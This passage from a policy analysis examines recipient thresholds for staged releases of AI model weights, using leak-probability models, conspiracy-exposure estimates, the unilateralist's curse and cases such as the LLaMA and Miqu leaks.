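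The EU's AI Act also uses 10,000, the figure NTIA gave as its first example, but as a measure of a model's market reach. Annex XIII lists the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk", a category that brings extra duties. One criterion is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

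These users need not have a copy of the weights. Companies that use a closed model through an API can count, but people who download an open model anonymously have not registered with anyone, so a popular open model could have few registered business users or none. The number is a proxy for how much European business relies on a model, which is reasonable for a market regulator to measure but of little use for assessing leaks. Reaching 10,000 users also does not by itself put a model in the category, because the other criteria include its size, the computing power used to train it and its benchmark results.

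Meta put a much larger number in its licence for Llama 2, an open-weight language model it released in July 2023. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. The total includes users of all products from the company and its affiliates, even those unrelated to Llama. The threshold is a proxy for being a competitor of roughly Meta's size. Any number of smaller companies could download the model under the standard licence, so the clause does not limit the number of copies.

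The clause is admirably predictable because Meta fixed the date, so a company could check its figures once and know its position for good. A recipient threshold can't offer quite the same certainty for a staged release, because the total keeps changing as the developer adds recipients.

### 9,999 vetted recipients or 50 unvetted ones

Suppose one developer gives its weights to 9,999 recipients. It checks each one's identity and security, and makes them all sign contracts that forbid passing the file on. Another developer brings memory sticks with an equally capable model to an open meeting and gives them to the 50 people who turn up. It takes no names and sets no terms. Here is how the different rules would treat the two releases, applying the securities and export rules by analogy:

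| Rule | 9,999 vetted recipients | 50 unvetted recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Public at 10,000 recipients | Not public, by one recipient | Not public |
| Public if anyone can download it from the internet | Not public | Not public |
| *Ralston Purina* | Private, if the developer can show that all the recipients are trustworthy | Public |
| Limit of 35 unvetted recipients | Within the limit, because none of them counts | Over the limit by 15 |
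| Export definition of "published" | Not published | Published |

A threshold of 10,000 recipients would not count the release to the 50 as public, even though the developer could not identify them and any of them could post the file without breaking a promise. The internet test would also miss this release until one of them posted the file. A test of conditions can therefore be as easy to get around as a number if it covers only websites. The export definition works better because it also takes into account whether recipients are free to pass the material on.

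Vetting alone does not make the release to 9,999 recipients safe. The expected number of recipients who leak the file is the number of recipients multiplied by the average chance that each one leaks it. The larger group is about 200 times the size of the smaller one, so vetting and contracts would have to make each recipient about 200 times less likely to leak the file for the two releases to have the same expected number of leaks. For example, if one in 20 of the people at the meeting would share it, no more than about one in 4,000 of the vetted recipients could. It would be hard to reduce the risk that much with an identity check and a contract, especially when some of the recipients are organisations with hundreds of staff. A rule that considered only whether the developer had vetted people would ignore the effect of the number of recipients.

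The most defensible rule would classify a release as public based on its conditions, and use the number of recipients only to decide how closely to supervise releases that aren't public. Weights would go into the open tier if anyone could get them without a real chance of refusal, or if recipients were free to pass them on. This would cover automatic approval, the memory sticks and the file that only a dozen people have found. Limited releases would have a low cap on unvetted recipients, similar to the SEC's 35, and inspections would begin once the number of vetted recipients reached a higher threshold. A regulator can't take that threshold from securities law, because it depends on how often vetted recipients leak weights and how much harm each additional copy makes possible.

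## Why risk should grow with the number of recipients

Each additional recipient may misuse the model or leak the weights to people the developer never approved. Both risks grow with the number of recipients, but at different rates, so a threshold that suits one may be far too high or too low for the other.

Misuse by recipients is roughly proportional to their number. If one recipient in 10,000 would use a model for a serious crime, a release to 100 recipients leads to 0.01 such crimes on average, a release to 10,000 leads to one, and a release to a million leads to 100. This is only a rough guide because recipients differ in what they can do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes so much expertise that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Misuse will also grow faster than the number of recipients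 if the developer starts with those it trusts most and works down its list.

Any single recipient can leak the weights. Once somebody posts the file publicly, any number of people can hold copies, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can make sure all the copies receive safety updates. A leak from a tier of 50 can therefore do as much harm as one from a tier of 5,000, and the size of the tier affects only how likely a leak is.

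Some leaks spread no further because whoever gets the file keeps it private. The calculations below treat every leak as if it became public, which is the cautious assumption.

### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose each recipient has the same probability, p, of leaking the weights within a year. A given recipient then keeps them safe with probability 1 − p. If recipients leak independently of one another, the probability that all N of them keep the weights safe is (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one leak is therefore:

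1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1%, a value chosen only for illustration, an average of one recipient in a thousand leaks the weights each year. The chance of at least one leak in a given year is then about 1% with 10 recipients, 9.5% with 100, 63% with 1,000 and over 99.9% with 10,000. A leak isn't certain with 1,000 recipients, even though they would produce one a year on average, because some years would have two or three leaks and others none.

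Here is the chance of at least one leak in a year for several values of p:

| Recipients | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

While the total chance of a leak is small, it is close to the number of recipients (N) times the chance that each one leaks the weights (p), so doubling the number of recipients roughly doubles it. Later recipients add less, because a leak has probably happened without them. At p = 0.1%, the first 1,000 recipients add 63 percentage points to the total chance, and the next 9,000 add only 37.

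The value of p affects whether the two figures in NTIA's question, 10,000 and 1 million recipients, should be separate tiers. At p = 0.1%, they are practically the same tier, since both releases will almost certainly leak within the year. At p = 0.001%, the smaller release has a 9.5% chance of leaking and the larger one is still nearly certain to leak, so a line between them would be useful.

Even at p = 0.1%, the two releases differ over short periods. The first leak would come after about five weeks on average with 10,000 recipients, and after about nine hours with a million. A developer might need secrecy for only a week, perhaps so that software companies can fix security holes the model has found. A leak within that week would have about a 17% chance with 10,000 recipients and would be almost certain with a million.

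### From an acceptable risk to a threshold

A regulator can also use the formula in reverse. It picks the highest chance of a leak it will accept, c, and solves for the number of recipients:

N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a ceiling of 5% a year, N is about 5 at p = 1%, 51 at p = 0.1% and 513 at p = 0.01%. For a ceiling this low, you can get close by dividing 5% by p. A regulator that underestimates p by a factor of ten will therefore set its threshold about ten times too high.

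With the same ceiling, a threshold of 10,000 would require p to be about one in 195,000 per year, and a threshold of 1 million would require about one in 19.5 million. Both standards are very demanding for organisations with staff turnover, backups and laptops.

The number of recipients allowed also depends on the ceiling. At p = 0.1%, a regulator that accepted a 1% chance of a leak would allow 10 recipients, while one that accepted a 50% chance would allow 693. The right ceiling can't be derived mathematically, because it depends on what a leak would do. A 50% chance may be acceptable for a model that writes basic essays but reckless for one that helps people make biological weapons.

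A threshold based on one year of risk is also too high for a model that stays dangerous for longer. If p is the same every year, the chance of a leak over t years is 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t), so five years with 10 recipients carry about the same risk as one year with 50. To keep the five-year risk below 5% at p = 0.1%, a regulator would have to cut the threshold from 51 recipients to 10.

The risk also adds up across models. If a regulator allowed ten models a 5% chance of leaking each, the chance that at least one leaked would be about 40%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of a similar problem with successive open releases, where each adds acceptable risk but the total becomes substantial.

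These thresholds also don't account for theft of the weights directly from the developer. If such theft had a 5% chance per year, adding 51 recipients at p = 0.1% would raise the total risk from 5% to just under 10%. The developer's own security would then matter as much as that of all 51 recipients combined.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula treats recipients as independent, but many will use the same cloud provider, server software or contractors. Suppose 1,000 recipients use the weights only through ten cloud hosts, and only the hosts can leak them. If each host has a leak rate of 0.1%, the chance of a leak is 1%, compared with 63% if every recipient kept its own copy. A host that serves 100 customers is a more attractive target for thieves, so its leak rate would probably be higher, but it would have to be about 95 times higher to cancel out the benefit of fewer places to attack.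 This supports the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's argument for keeping weights in few places, though there may be far fewer places than recipients.

Recipients also have different leak rates. Suppose a developer chooses 990 recipients with excellent security, each with a 0.001% chance of leaking in a year, and ten careless ones, each with a 1% chance. The chance that at least one of the 990 leaks in a year is 1.0%, while for the ten it is 9.6%. Removing the ten would cut the total risk from about 10.5% to 1.0%, while removing 500 of the careful recipients would cut it only to 10.0%. A regulator that inspected a few typical recipients would probably see only careful ones and conclude that the whole tier had a 1% chance of leaking. Inspectors should therefore spend most of their time looking for the weakest recipients.

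A recipient's leak rate may also change over time. It is probably highest when a model is new and in demand, and falls once people can download something better. But old copies get forgotten on servers that nobody updates, and employees who signed the original agreement leave. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

The most doubtful assumption is that p stays the same as the developer adds recipients. A developer can visit 100 laboratories and check their security, but with 10,000 it can do little more than read the forms they send in. Suppose p is 0.01% in the small tier and 0.1% in the large one. The chance of a leak then rises from 1% to over 99.9%. If the developer had vetted the large tier as thoroughly as the small one, the chance would have risen to 63%.

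The value of the model also affects p. A model that can find security holes no other model can will attract spies and criminals who would ignore an ordinary chatbot. A good record with older models may therefore be weak evidence of how well the same recipients would protect a much more capable one.

### Estimating the leak rate from exposed secrets

The values of p so far are invented. One published estimate of how often people leak secrets comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would soon have come to light. He took three real secrets that had become public and estimated how many people could have exposed each one and how long it had lasted. He then assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and solved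 for the leak rate:

| Secret | People | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00041% |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00042% |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

Grimes used the lowest leak rate, to give conspiracy theorists the benefit of the doubt. He also started from an acceptable risk and calculated how many people could share a secret, as a regulator would. To keep the chance of exposure below 5%, at most about 2,500 people could share a secret for five years, or 1,257 for ten.

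If recipients of model weights leaked at the lowest of these rates, a release to 10,000 recipients would have a 4% chance of leaking in a year. At the highest rate, it would have a 91% chance. If the yearly chance of a leak were capped at 5%, the threshold would be about 12,500 recipients at the lowest rate and 209 at the highest. A regulator could therefore use Grimes's lowest rate to defend a threshold of 10,000, or the highest rate to reject a threshold of 210.

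Grimes's rates are for individual people, so the lowest rate is much less reassuring when recipients are organisations. If 100 people at each of 10,000 organisations can copy the file, it has about a 98% chance of leaking within a year even at that rate.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes estimated the leak rate only from secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that people have kept, so the true rate could be much lower. Hagen also argues that Grimes's three cases are too different to share one rate. For example, researchers had published results from the Tuskegee study in medical journals, while Edward Snowden took extraordinary personal risks to reveal PRISM.

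The numbers of people, on the other hand, are probably far too high, which makes the leak rate too low. For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, the journalist Martin Robbins suggests that the real number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew about PRISM, the leak rate would be 0.041%, a hundred times Grimes's figure. Dentith (2019), in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, notes that Grimes overestimated the numbers on purpose, to get the lowest plausible rate. Grimes accepts that choosing exposed secrets may have biased the rate upwards, but thinks his cautious choices outweigh this. He may be right, but we can't check without knowing how many secrets were never exposed.

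Dentith also objected, in a passage Hagen quotes, that the people who exposed the three secrets were not conspirators. Snowden, for instance, discovered the surveillance and reported it. Hagen replies that all three men at least worked for the institutions involved. The distinction matters less for model weights, since an employee who finds the file on a shared drive can leak it whether or not he was supposed to have it.

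Weights also differ from conspiracies in ways that affect how often they leak and how much damage a leak does. Hagen points out that a leak doesn't always expose a conspiracy, because people may not believe it. Several people have made apparent confessions about the assassination of President Kennedy without settling the question. By contrast, anyone can test leaked weights by running them. A secret operation can also give each participant only a small part of the secret, while every recipient of a model gets the whole file. Both differences make a single leak of weights more damaging. But most recipients have no wrongdoing to expose, so they lack one of the main motives for leaking in Grimes's cases.

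His formula has two mathematical problems that matter for thresholds. The first is that it uses the probability of a leak in a year, which can't exceed 100%, instead of the average number of leaks per year. As a result, it never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know the secret. For a moon-landing hoax with 411,000 participants, it therefore takes 3.68 years for the chance of exposure to reach 95%, compared with about 1.8 years under the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t).

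The second problem affects secrets whose number of keepers changes over time. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, noticed that some of Grimes's curves for the total chance of exposure went down as participants died. An exposed secret can't become secret again, so the total can never fall. The journal's handling editor agreed that this was an error but replied that the main conclusions still stood because they relied on a constant number of people. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, added up the risk over time instead.

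A staged release needs the corrected method because the number of recipients changes by design. Suppose 50 recipients hold a developer's weights in the first year, 500 in the second and 5,000 in the third, with p = 0.01% throughout. The chance that the weights have leaked is 0.5% after one year, 5% after two and 43% after three, so most of the risk comes from the last stage.

A small release may still be safe if it stays small. Ross points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments like Grimes's don't show that a small group will fail to keep a secret if it never needs to recruit anyone else. If one person at each of a dozen laboratories can copy a model's weights, even Grimes's highest rate gives less than a 2% chance of a leak over five years.

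### Leaks by people who mean well

Choosing only recipients with good intentions may not be enough to lower p. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, working paper, 2013; published as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, 2016) explains why by considering groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. In one of its examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

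In their mathematical model, each of N people wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm. Nobody knows the action's true value, so each person estimates it with some random error. If the action is harmful, each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for leaks.

The chance that somebody acts rises quickly with the number of people. If the true value of the action is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly favouring the action. With only four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. It requires no selfishness or bias, because the person with the most favourable estimate always makes the decision.

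For model weights, the action is publication. A recipient who sincerely believes that everyone should have access to powerful AI may decide that the benefits of publishing a particular model outweigh the danger. For the chance that someone mistakenly publishes to fall to 5%, publication has to be 2.2 standard deviations worse than neutral with four recipients, and 4.4 with 10,000. A large tier would therefore be safe only for weights so obviously dangerous to publish that almost no recipient could misjudge the danger.

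These figures also assume that people's errors are independent. A developer could reduce the errors by telling recipients exactly why it considers the weights dangerous, although for some models that explanation would itself be dangerous. The paper also proposes that each person demand stronger evidence as the group grows. In one example, people in a group of four should act only if they estimate the value of acting at 1 or more, rather than at anything above zero.

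The most practical remedy for weights is for recipients to let someone else decide whether to redistribute them, even if they disagree with the decision. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest deferring to existing institutions or to a majority vote. A contract that forbids redistribution similarly leaves the decision to the developer. This lowers p, but only among recipients who keep their promises even when they think doing so is harmful.

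*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* admits that history doesn't clearly support its advice. Many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Under a strict rule of deference, Galileo would have had to stop promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, and Daniel Ellsberg could not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the US government's secret history of the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses this admission to argue that unilateral action has usually been beneficial.

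Bostrom and his co-authors reply that the successes of acting alone may be easier to remember than the failures. They also suggest that people in the past were too deferential for other reasons, so a bias towards acting alone partly corrected this. Neither reply shows that leaks of model weights would be harmful on balance. The curse applies only when publication would do more harm than good, and for many models it would not.

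### Counting the benefits

The calculations so far treat each recipient only as a source of risk, but recipients also find flaws, build defences and use the model for ordinary work. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* says that sharing weights helps research, including safety research, and makes flaws easier to detect. Because training is expensive, many researchers outside rich companies can do certain studies only if someone shares the weights, as Hugging Face told NTIA.

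The chance that outside scrutiny finds a flaw follows the same formula as the chance of a leak. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and each recipient has a 5% chance of finding it within a year. The chance that at least one recipient finds it is 1 − 0.95^N, which reaches 40% with 10 recipients and 98% with 78. After that, extra recipients add almost nothing to the chance of finding the flaw but continue to add to the risk of a leak.

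In the next table, finding the flaw is worth 100 points and p is 0.1%. The table shows the average score for each size of release, first if a leak subtracts 100 points and then if it subtracts 1,000. For simplicity, it leaves out misuse by the recipients themselves.

| Recipients | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance of a leak | Score if a leak costs 100 | Score if a leak costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
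| 10 | 40% | 1.0% | 39 | 30 |
| 33 | 82% | 3.2% | 78 | 49 |
| 78 | 98% | 7.5% | 91 | 23 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 37 | −532 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0 | −900 |

The best number of recipients is 78 in the first case and about 33 in the second. If a leak subtracted 10,000 points, adding even the first recipient would do more harm than good on average. The best threshold can therefore be lower than the largest one that keeps the risk below a ceiling. In the second case, a 5% ceiling would allow 51 recipients, but the developer would do better to stop at about 33.

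Other benefits keep growing as recipients are added. A hospital that uses the model on confidential records helps its own patients, however many other hospitals do the same. A company that uses it to find security holes in its own software makes that software safer. If each recipient's own use is worth even 0.1 points, the score for 10,000 recipients in the second case rises from −900 to 100, well above the 52 points for a release to 33.

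A release to 1,000 recipients would then have the worst score in the table, −432, because it carries most of the risk of a leak but benefits only a tenth as many recipients as a release to 10,000. At this leak rate, a developer does better with a very small or very large release, which is awkward for a scheme that widens access gradually. Middle tiers make more sense if p is much lower. At p = 0.001%, the release to 1,000 would score 190.

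Only benefits that require a copy of the weights should count in favor of releasing them. If a company could scan its software just as well through an API, giving it the weights would add risk for no gain. Hospitals that can't send records to outsiders have a better case for receiving the weights, as do researchers who need to study or alter the model's internal workings.

The harm from a leak also depends on what people can already get elsewhere. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. A leak of one more model at that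 level would have added little risk. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which sees clear benefits in open weights, says it is unclear how much risk they add compared with closed models.

If a comparable open model came out and reduced the harm a leak would do from 1,000 points to 100, the best number of recipients in the table would rise from about 33 to 78, even though the recipients were no less likely to leak the weights. A threshold written into law would need revising whenever such a model came out.

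## Copying, and how limited releases have become public

The leak rate p covers every kind of leak by a recipient, from a forgotten backup to a deliberate upload. Its value depends on how hard it is to get the weights out and pass them on. A few limited releases give some idea of how hard this is and how much a developer can recover afterwards.

### Why weights spread so easily

A file of weights, unlike a stolen centrifuge, can be in many places at once, and every copy works exactly as well as the original, even a copy of a copy. Anyone who receives the file can check that it is intact using a checksum, a short code computed from the whole file that almost certainly changes if a single number does.

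The main physical obstacle is size. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, that comes to one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The largest model in Meta's LLaMA family, from 2023, has 65 billion weights and takes up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Here is how long each file takes to send if the connection runs at full speed:

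| Connection speed | LLaMA 65B (130 gigabytes) | Kimi K2 (1 terabyte) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 17 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 1.7 minutes | 13 minutes |

An employee with an ordinary office connection could therefore upload even the larger model over a weekend. If every holder then sends one copy to one new person every 2.2 hours, the number of holders doubles each round and passes 10,000 after 14 rounds, or about 31 hours.

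BitTorrent can be faster still. It splits a file into small pieces, and each downloader shares the pieces it already has while it waits for the rest, so the first uploader may have to send little more than one complete copy. In practice, the limit on copying is probably how many people want a terabyte of model weights.

### LLaMA

Meta (2023) announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February. The announcement described Meta as "publicly releasing" the model, but people had to apply for the weights. According to CyberScoop, Meta planned to approve researchers case by case. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* also lists government officials and members of civil society as eligible for access. This was a gated release in which a person, rather than a script, decided who received the weights.

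Meta's limited release of LLaMA lasted about a week. A user called llamanon posted a BitTorrent link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on Thursday 2 March according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, or on the Friday according to CyberScoop. Analytics India Magazine lists only the smallest and largest models in this first link, while *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says it contained the entire package. Somebody then suggested adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub to "save bandwidth", and included Meta's application form as a joke.

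It isn't clear how many recipients Meta had approved by then. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked for the number in a letter of 6 June 2023 (U.S. Senate, 2023). When Meta launched Llama 2 that July, it mentioned more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model, but it didn't necessarily approve them all, and many may have come after the leak.

Without this number, nobody can work out a leak rate. One leak in a week from 1,000 recipients would suggest that about 5% of recipients leak per year, while one from 10,000 would suggest about 0.5%. Even the lower figure is roughly 20 times the highest rate that Grimes estimated from exposed secrets. Both are probably too high for limited releases in general, since people study LLaMA because it leaked.

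Meta said it would continue to give its tools to approved researchers, Nellis reports in *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims*. In a statement, the company said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but it still thought its approach balanced "responsibility and openness".

At first, running the models was harder than downloading them. Analytics India Magazine reported that the smallest one initially needed close to 30 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card. Over the weekend after the leak, people stored its weights at lower precision and got it running on a single RTX 3060, a card made for video games. A regulator could not have relied on the need for expensive hardware to limit the damage for more than a few days, at least for the smallest model.

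The senators said Meta "should have known" that LLaMA would spread widely given its "seemingly minimal protections". This seems fair, because Meta was giving complete copies to strangers based on an application form, and interest in language models was enormous three months after ChatGPT came out. But the misuse the senators could cite by June was fairly mild. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app. The letter also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and then taken down because it gave incorrect and troubling answers. The leak is much better evidence about how fast weights spread than about how much harm they do.

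### Miqu

A Mistral AI model leaked from a far smaller group of recipients. Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted the language model miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that people soon noticed it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model.

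Mensch said Mistral had built the model from Llama 2 so that it could start working with "a few selected customers". He didn't say how many customers there were or when they received it. Mistral finished the main training in late September 2023, on the day it released another model, Mistral 7B, so the customers kept the weights private for at most four months.

The word "few" may be misleading here, because the leak came from one employee, and even a few customers can have hundreds of employees able to copy the file.

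The leaker posted a quantised version, which takes up less space. Another user converted it back to a higher-precision format, although this can't restore the detail lost in quantisation. The loss didn't matter much to people who wanted to use the model, so a leaker can send a much smaller file than the one the developer handed over.

Mensch left a comment on Hugging Face saying that the poster "might consider attribution", but he didn't demand that the site remove the model. The files were still up when VentureBeat published its article. Mistral had little to lose, since the model was old and, in Mensch's words, the company had distributed it "quite openly". The customers might have been more careful with a model Mistral was anxious to protect, though the employee probably wouldn't have leaked one that nobody wanted.

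### Thefts and insiders

NovelAI, a company that sells AI tools for writing and making pictures, launched its image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later it learned that someone had broken into its code repositories, and the model's weights were soon circulating on BitTorrent. NovelAI acknowledged the breach, but other people went on using the model and building derivative models from it. A recipient threshold could not have helped, because NovelAI had not given the weights to anyone.

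Insiders can also take files from companies with far larger security budgets. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who, prosecutors said, moved more than 500 confidential files to his personal cloud account over roughly a year. They also alleged that an intern used his identification card so that he would seem to be at the office while he was in China. A jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets, and in September 2026 a judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison. (The judge had overturned a further conviction for economic espionage.)

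Ding's files concerned Google's data centres, and Mint doesn't mention any weights. A terabyte leaving a network should be easier to notice than 500 documents, so Google might have caught someone who tried to take a large model, but a hospital or a small laboratory might not.

In April 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), a reporter at Fortune, covered a more recent breach in which outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies. The weights were not taken, and because Anthropic ran the model itself, it could still shut the outsiders out. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes another case from that autumn, in which Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported their accounts.

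It is unclear whether any limited release of weights leaked in 2025 or 2026. Nobody keeps a register of such leaks, and a company that dealt with one privately would have little reason to announce it.

### Releases that held

A list of leaks alone overstates the leak rate, as with Grimes's exposed secrets, because it omits releases that didn't leak. Hugging Face's reply to NTIA names OpenAI's GPT-2 among past staged releases. In August 2019, OpenAI named four research institutions that were studying unpublished versions of GPT-2. It published the largest version that November. No leak from the four institutions is publicly known.

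This is encouraging but proves very little. Four recipients holding the weights for three months add up to one recipient-year. Even if half of all recipients leaked the weights every year, a release that small and short would have a 50% chance of ending without a leak.

Meta's OPT-175B is a better comparison for LLaMA. Meta began offering it to researchers on request in May 2022, under much the same arrangement. Vice described the LLaMA leak in March 2023 as the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public. If that is right, OPT-175B had gone about ten months without leaking, while LLaMA leaked after one week.

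The most likely explanation is demand. OPT-175B has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so hardly anyone could run it at home. The smallest LLaMA model could soon run on a gaming graphics card, and it was released when far more people wanted a model like ChatGPT that they could run themselves. A leak rate estimated from an unpopular model could be far too low for a popular one.

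Image generators also attract many amateurs. In 2023 Stability AI offered SDXL 0.9 to researchers who applied with an academic email address, planning to collect feedback for a limited period and publish version 1.0 in mid-July. Members of image-generation forums reported leaked copies before the full release, so the restriction may not have kept the model among approved researchers. But the leak mattered less because Stability AI intended to publish a better version within weeks.

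Cloud companies have the best record of keeping weights private. Amazon, for example, serves Anthropic's Claude models from its own data centres, so copies of some of the world's most valuable weights are on machines that Anthropic doesn't own. No leak of those weights is publicly known. Large cloud hosts have expert security staff, and they would lose a lot of business if customers stopped trusting them with data. Their record suggests that a few very capable recipients can keep weights private for years, but it is weak evidence of what 10,000 universities, start-ups and hospitals would do.

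### What takedowns achieved

Meta was slow to act against copies of LLaMA. In a notice dated 20 March, about 18 days after the leak, an agent for Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a repository for downloading the models. The agent said that all or most of the repository's forks, which are other users' own versions of it, also infringed Meta's copyright, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

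Meta also asked Hugging Face to remove a Space, a page that runs a demonstration of a model. Hugging Face staff member osanseviero announced the request in *Legal issue(s)* and asked both sides to discuss the matter in public. Hugging Face was investigating, a slower process than GitHub's.

A single letter targeted 403 repositories, but it did not affect the copies on people's own computers or the torrents. In June, well after these notices, the senators wrote that LLaMA would "always be available to bad actors". NTIA similarly concluded that weights are difficult to "un-release", so restrictions work best on models that are not yet widely available.

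Hugging Face makes a reasonable case for platforms acting anyway. They can add warnings to a model's page, put the model behind a gate, steer people towards safer models, or remove it, which the company says can drastically reduce its availability. GitHub similarly argues that most people find models through popular platforms. Hugging Face concedes that updating or removing files shared by torrent often depends on other channels. A takedown probably reduces the number of casual users, but it has much less effect on people determined enough to look for a torrent, who are the main concern with the most dangerous models.

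The legal basis for takedowns is also uncertain. Meta's notice claimed copyright in LLaMA, but copyright usually protects the work of human authors, and an automatic process produces a model's weights. If courts decided that copyright doesn't cover weights, developers would need other legal grounds for sending takedown requests to platforms that had never signed a contract with them.

A list of recipients can also become useless when someone reposts a gated model. Meta put later Llama models behind an approval page on Hugging Face, but NousResearch, an open-source AI group, and Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, have posted copies that people can download without asking Meta or appearing on its list of approved applicants. Llama licences since the second version allow redistribution on certain conditions, so these copies don't necessarily break any promise.

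The original LLaMA licence was stricter, yet converted copies of that model stayed on Hugging Face long after the takedown requests. Someone posted one of them under the name huggyllama, telling visitors to use it only if Meta had approved them and trusting them to comply. It is unclear how many gated models have ungated copies on the platform, and a regulator would want to find out before relying on gates.

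A staged release can therefore stop or widen, but it can't reliably shrink. A developer that finds a serious problem after releasing weights to 500 recipients can refuse to add more. It can also ask the 500 to delete their files, and the honest ones probably will. But it has no good way to confirm that every backup is gone, so it can't return to a tier of 50.

### Contracts

A contract can prevent some leaks by giving recipients a reason to be careful, and it lets the developer sue after a leak, but it doesn't physically stop anyone from copying a file. Stability AI's *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* applied to "you, or your employer or other entity", depending on whom the applicant was acting for. The difference matters because an employer that is liable for a leak has a reason to restrict access to the file and train its staff, whereas a student who signs alone may have no money to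 pay damages.

The developer's contract gives it no claim against strangers who download leaked weights, because they never signed it. To sue the recipient who leaked the weights, the developer has to know who it was. Ordinary detective work might be enough with a dozen recipients, but a careful leaker would be very hard to find among thousands who all received identical files.

### Marked copies

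Developers can make each copy slightly different so that they can trace a leaked copy to its recipient. One method is to nudge selected weights up or down by tiny amounts, in a pattern unique to each recipient. The changes are too small to affect the model noticeably. If a copy turns up online, the developer compares those weights with its records to find the matching pattern.

This takes very little room. A pattern of 14 ups and downs has 16,384 possible versions, enough to give each of 10,000 recipients a different one. A large model has billions of weights, so the developer can repeat the pattern many thousands of times to help it survive if some marks are lost.

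The mark that identifies each copy has to survive attempts to remove it. Rounding the weights can erase very small changes, and fine-tuning shifts many weights at once. Two recipients could also compare their copies to see where they differ, then average the two. Cryptographers have designed codes that can identify at least one member of such a group, though the length of the codes grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Cryptographers generally assume that the group can alter only the positions where its copies differ, which is a poor assumption for weights because anyone can add a little noise to all of them.

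The two best-known leaks may both have involved identifying marks. Analytics India Magazine reported that llamanon had left in the LLaMA files a unique identifier meant to catch leakers. This is a single trade-press report, and Meta's statement to Reuters doesn't mention an identifier. The magazine added that Meta seemed to have taken no action after several days, and that the torrent still worked. If the identifier was in an accompanying file rather than in the weights, a more careful leaker could have deleted it.

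Mensch described the Miqu copy as watermarked and knew that it came from a customer's employee, but he didn't say whether he learned this from the watermark. Neither mark prevented the file from being posted online.

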